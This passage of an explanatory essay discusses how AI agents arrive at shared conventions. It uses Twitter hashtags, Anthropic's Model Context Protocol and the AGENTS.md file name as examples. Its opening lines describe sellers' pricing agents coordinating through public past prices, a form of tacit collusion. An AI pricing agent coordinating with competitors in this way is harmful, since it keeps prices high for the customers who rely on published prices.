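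Past prices are public, and they help these agents coordinate in the way that visible hashtags helped Twitter's users. A regulator who wanted to prevent this might try to delay or obscure the information that sellers' programs receive, but customers also use published prices to find the cheapest station.

### Standards that developers published

Software developers have mostly set conventions for their agents rather than waiting for the agents to settle on them. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. It specifies how to describe what a tool can do, how an application calls the tool, and what form the result takes. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025.

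Tacit agreement would be a poor way to arrive at such rules because so many details have to match, and a single mismatch can stop a program from working. If two developers guessed ten details independently, with a 90% chance of matching on each, they would match on all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A mismatch between hashtags matters less, since a person who searches for #LeedsFlood can also try #LeedsFloods.

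AGENTS.md is a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular project, for example how to run its tests. Each coding tool used to look for a file with its own name, such as CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md, so a project that wanted to support several tools needed several files. Any common name would have worked, so choosing one was nearly a pure coordination game. Two similar names still competed. Amp, a coding tool, promoted AGENT.md, while OpenAI used AGENTS.md, and in 2025 Amp switched to OpenAI's version.

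Nobody could force developers to use MCP or AGENTS.md, just as nobody could make Twitter's users type #. But the developers of the two standards published exactly what others should do, and they could discuss it with one another. In December 2025 both standards moved to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, where competing companies could discuss changes.

Neither standard includes a rule for tagging floods. The two Leeds firms could publish one themselves, perhaps "the name of the town followed by Flood", and put it in their agents' instructions. Their agents would then use the same tag from the first post, if both firms knew about the rule and chose to follow it.
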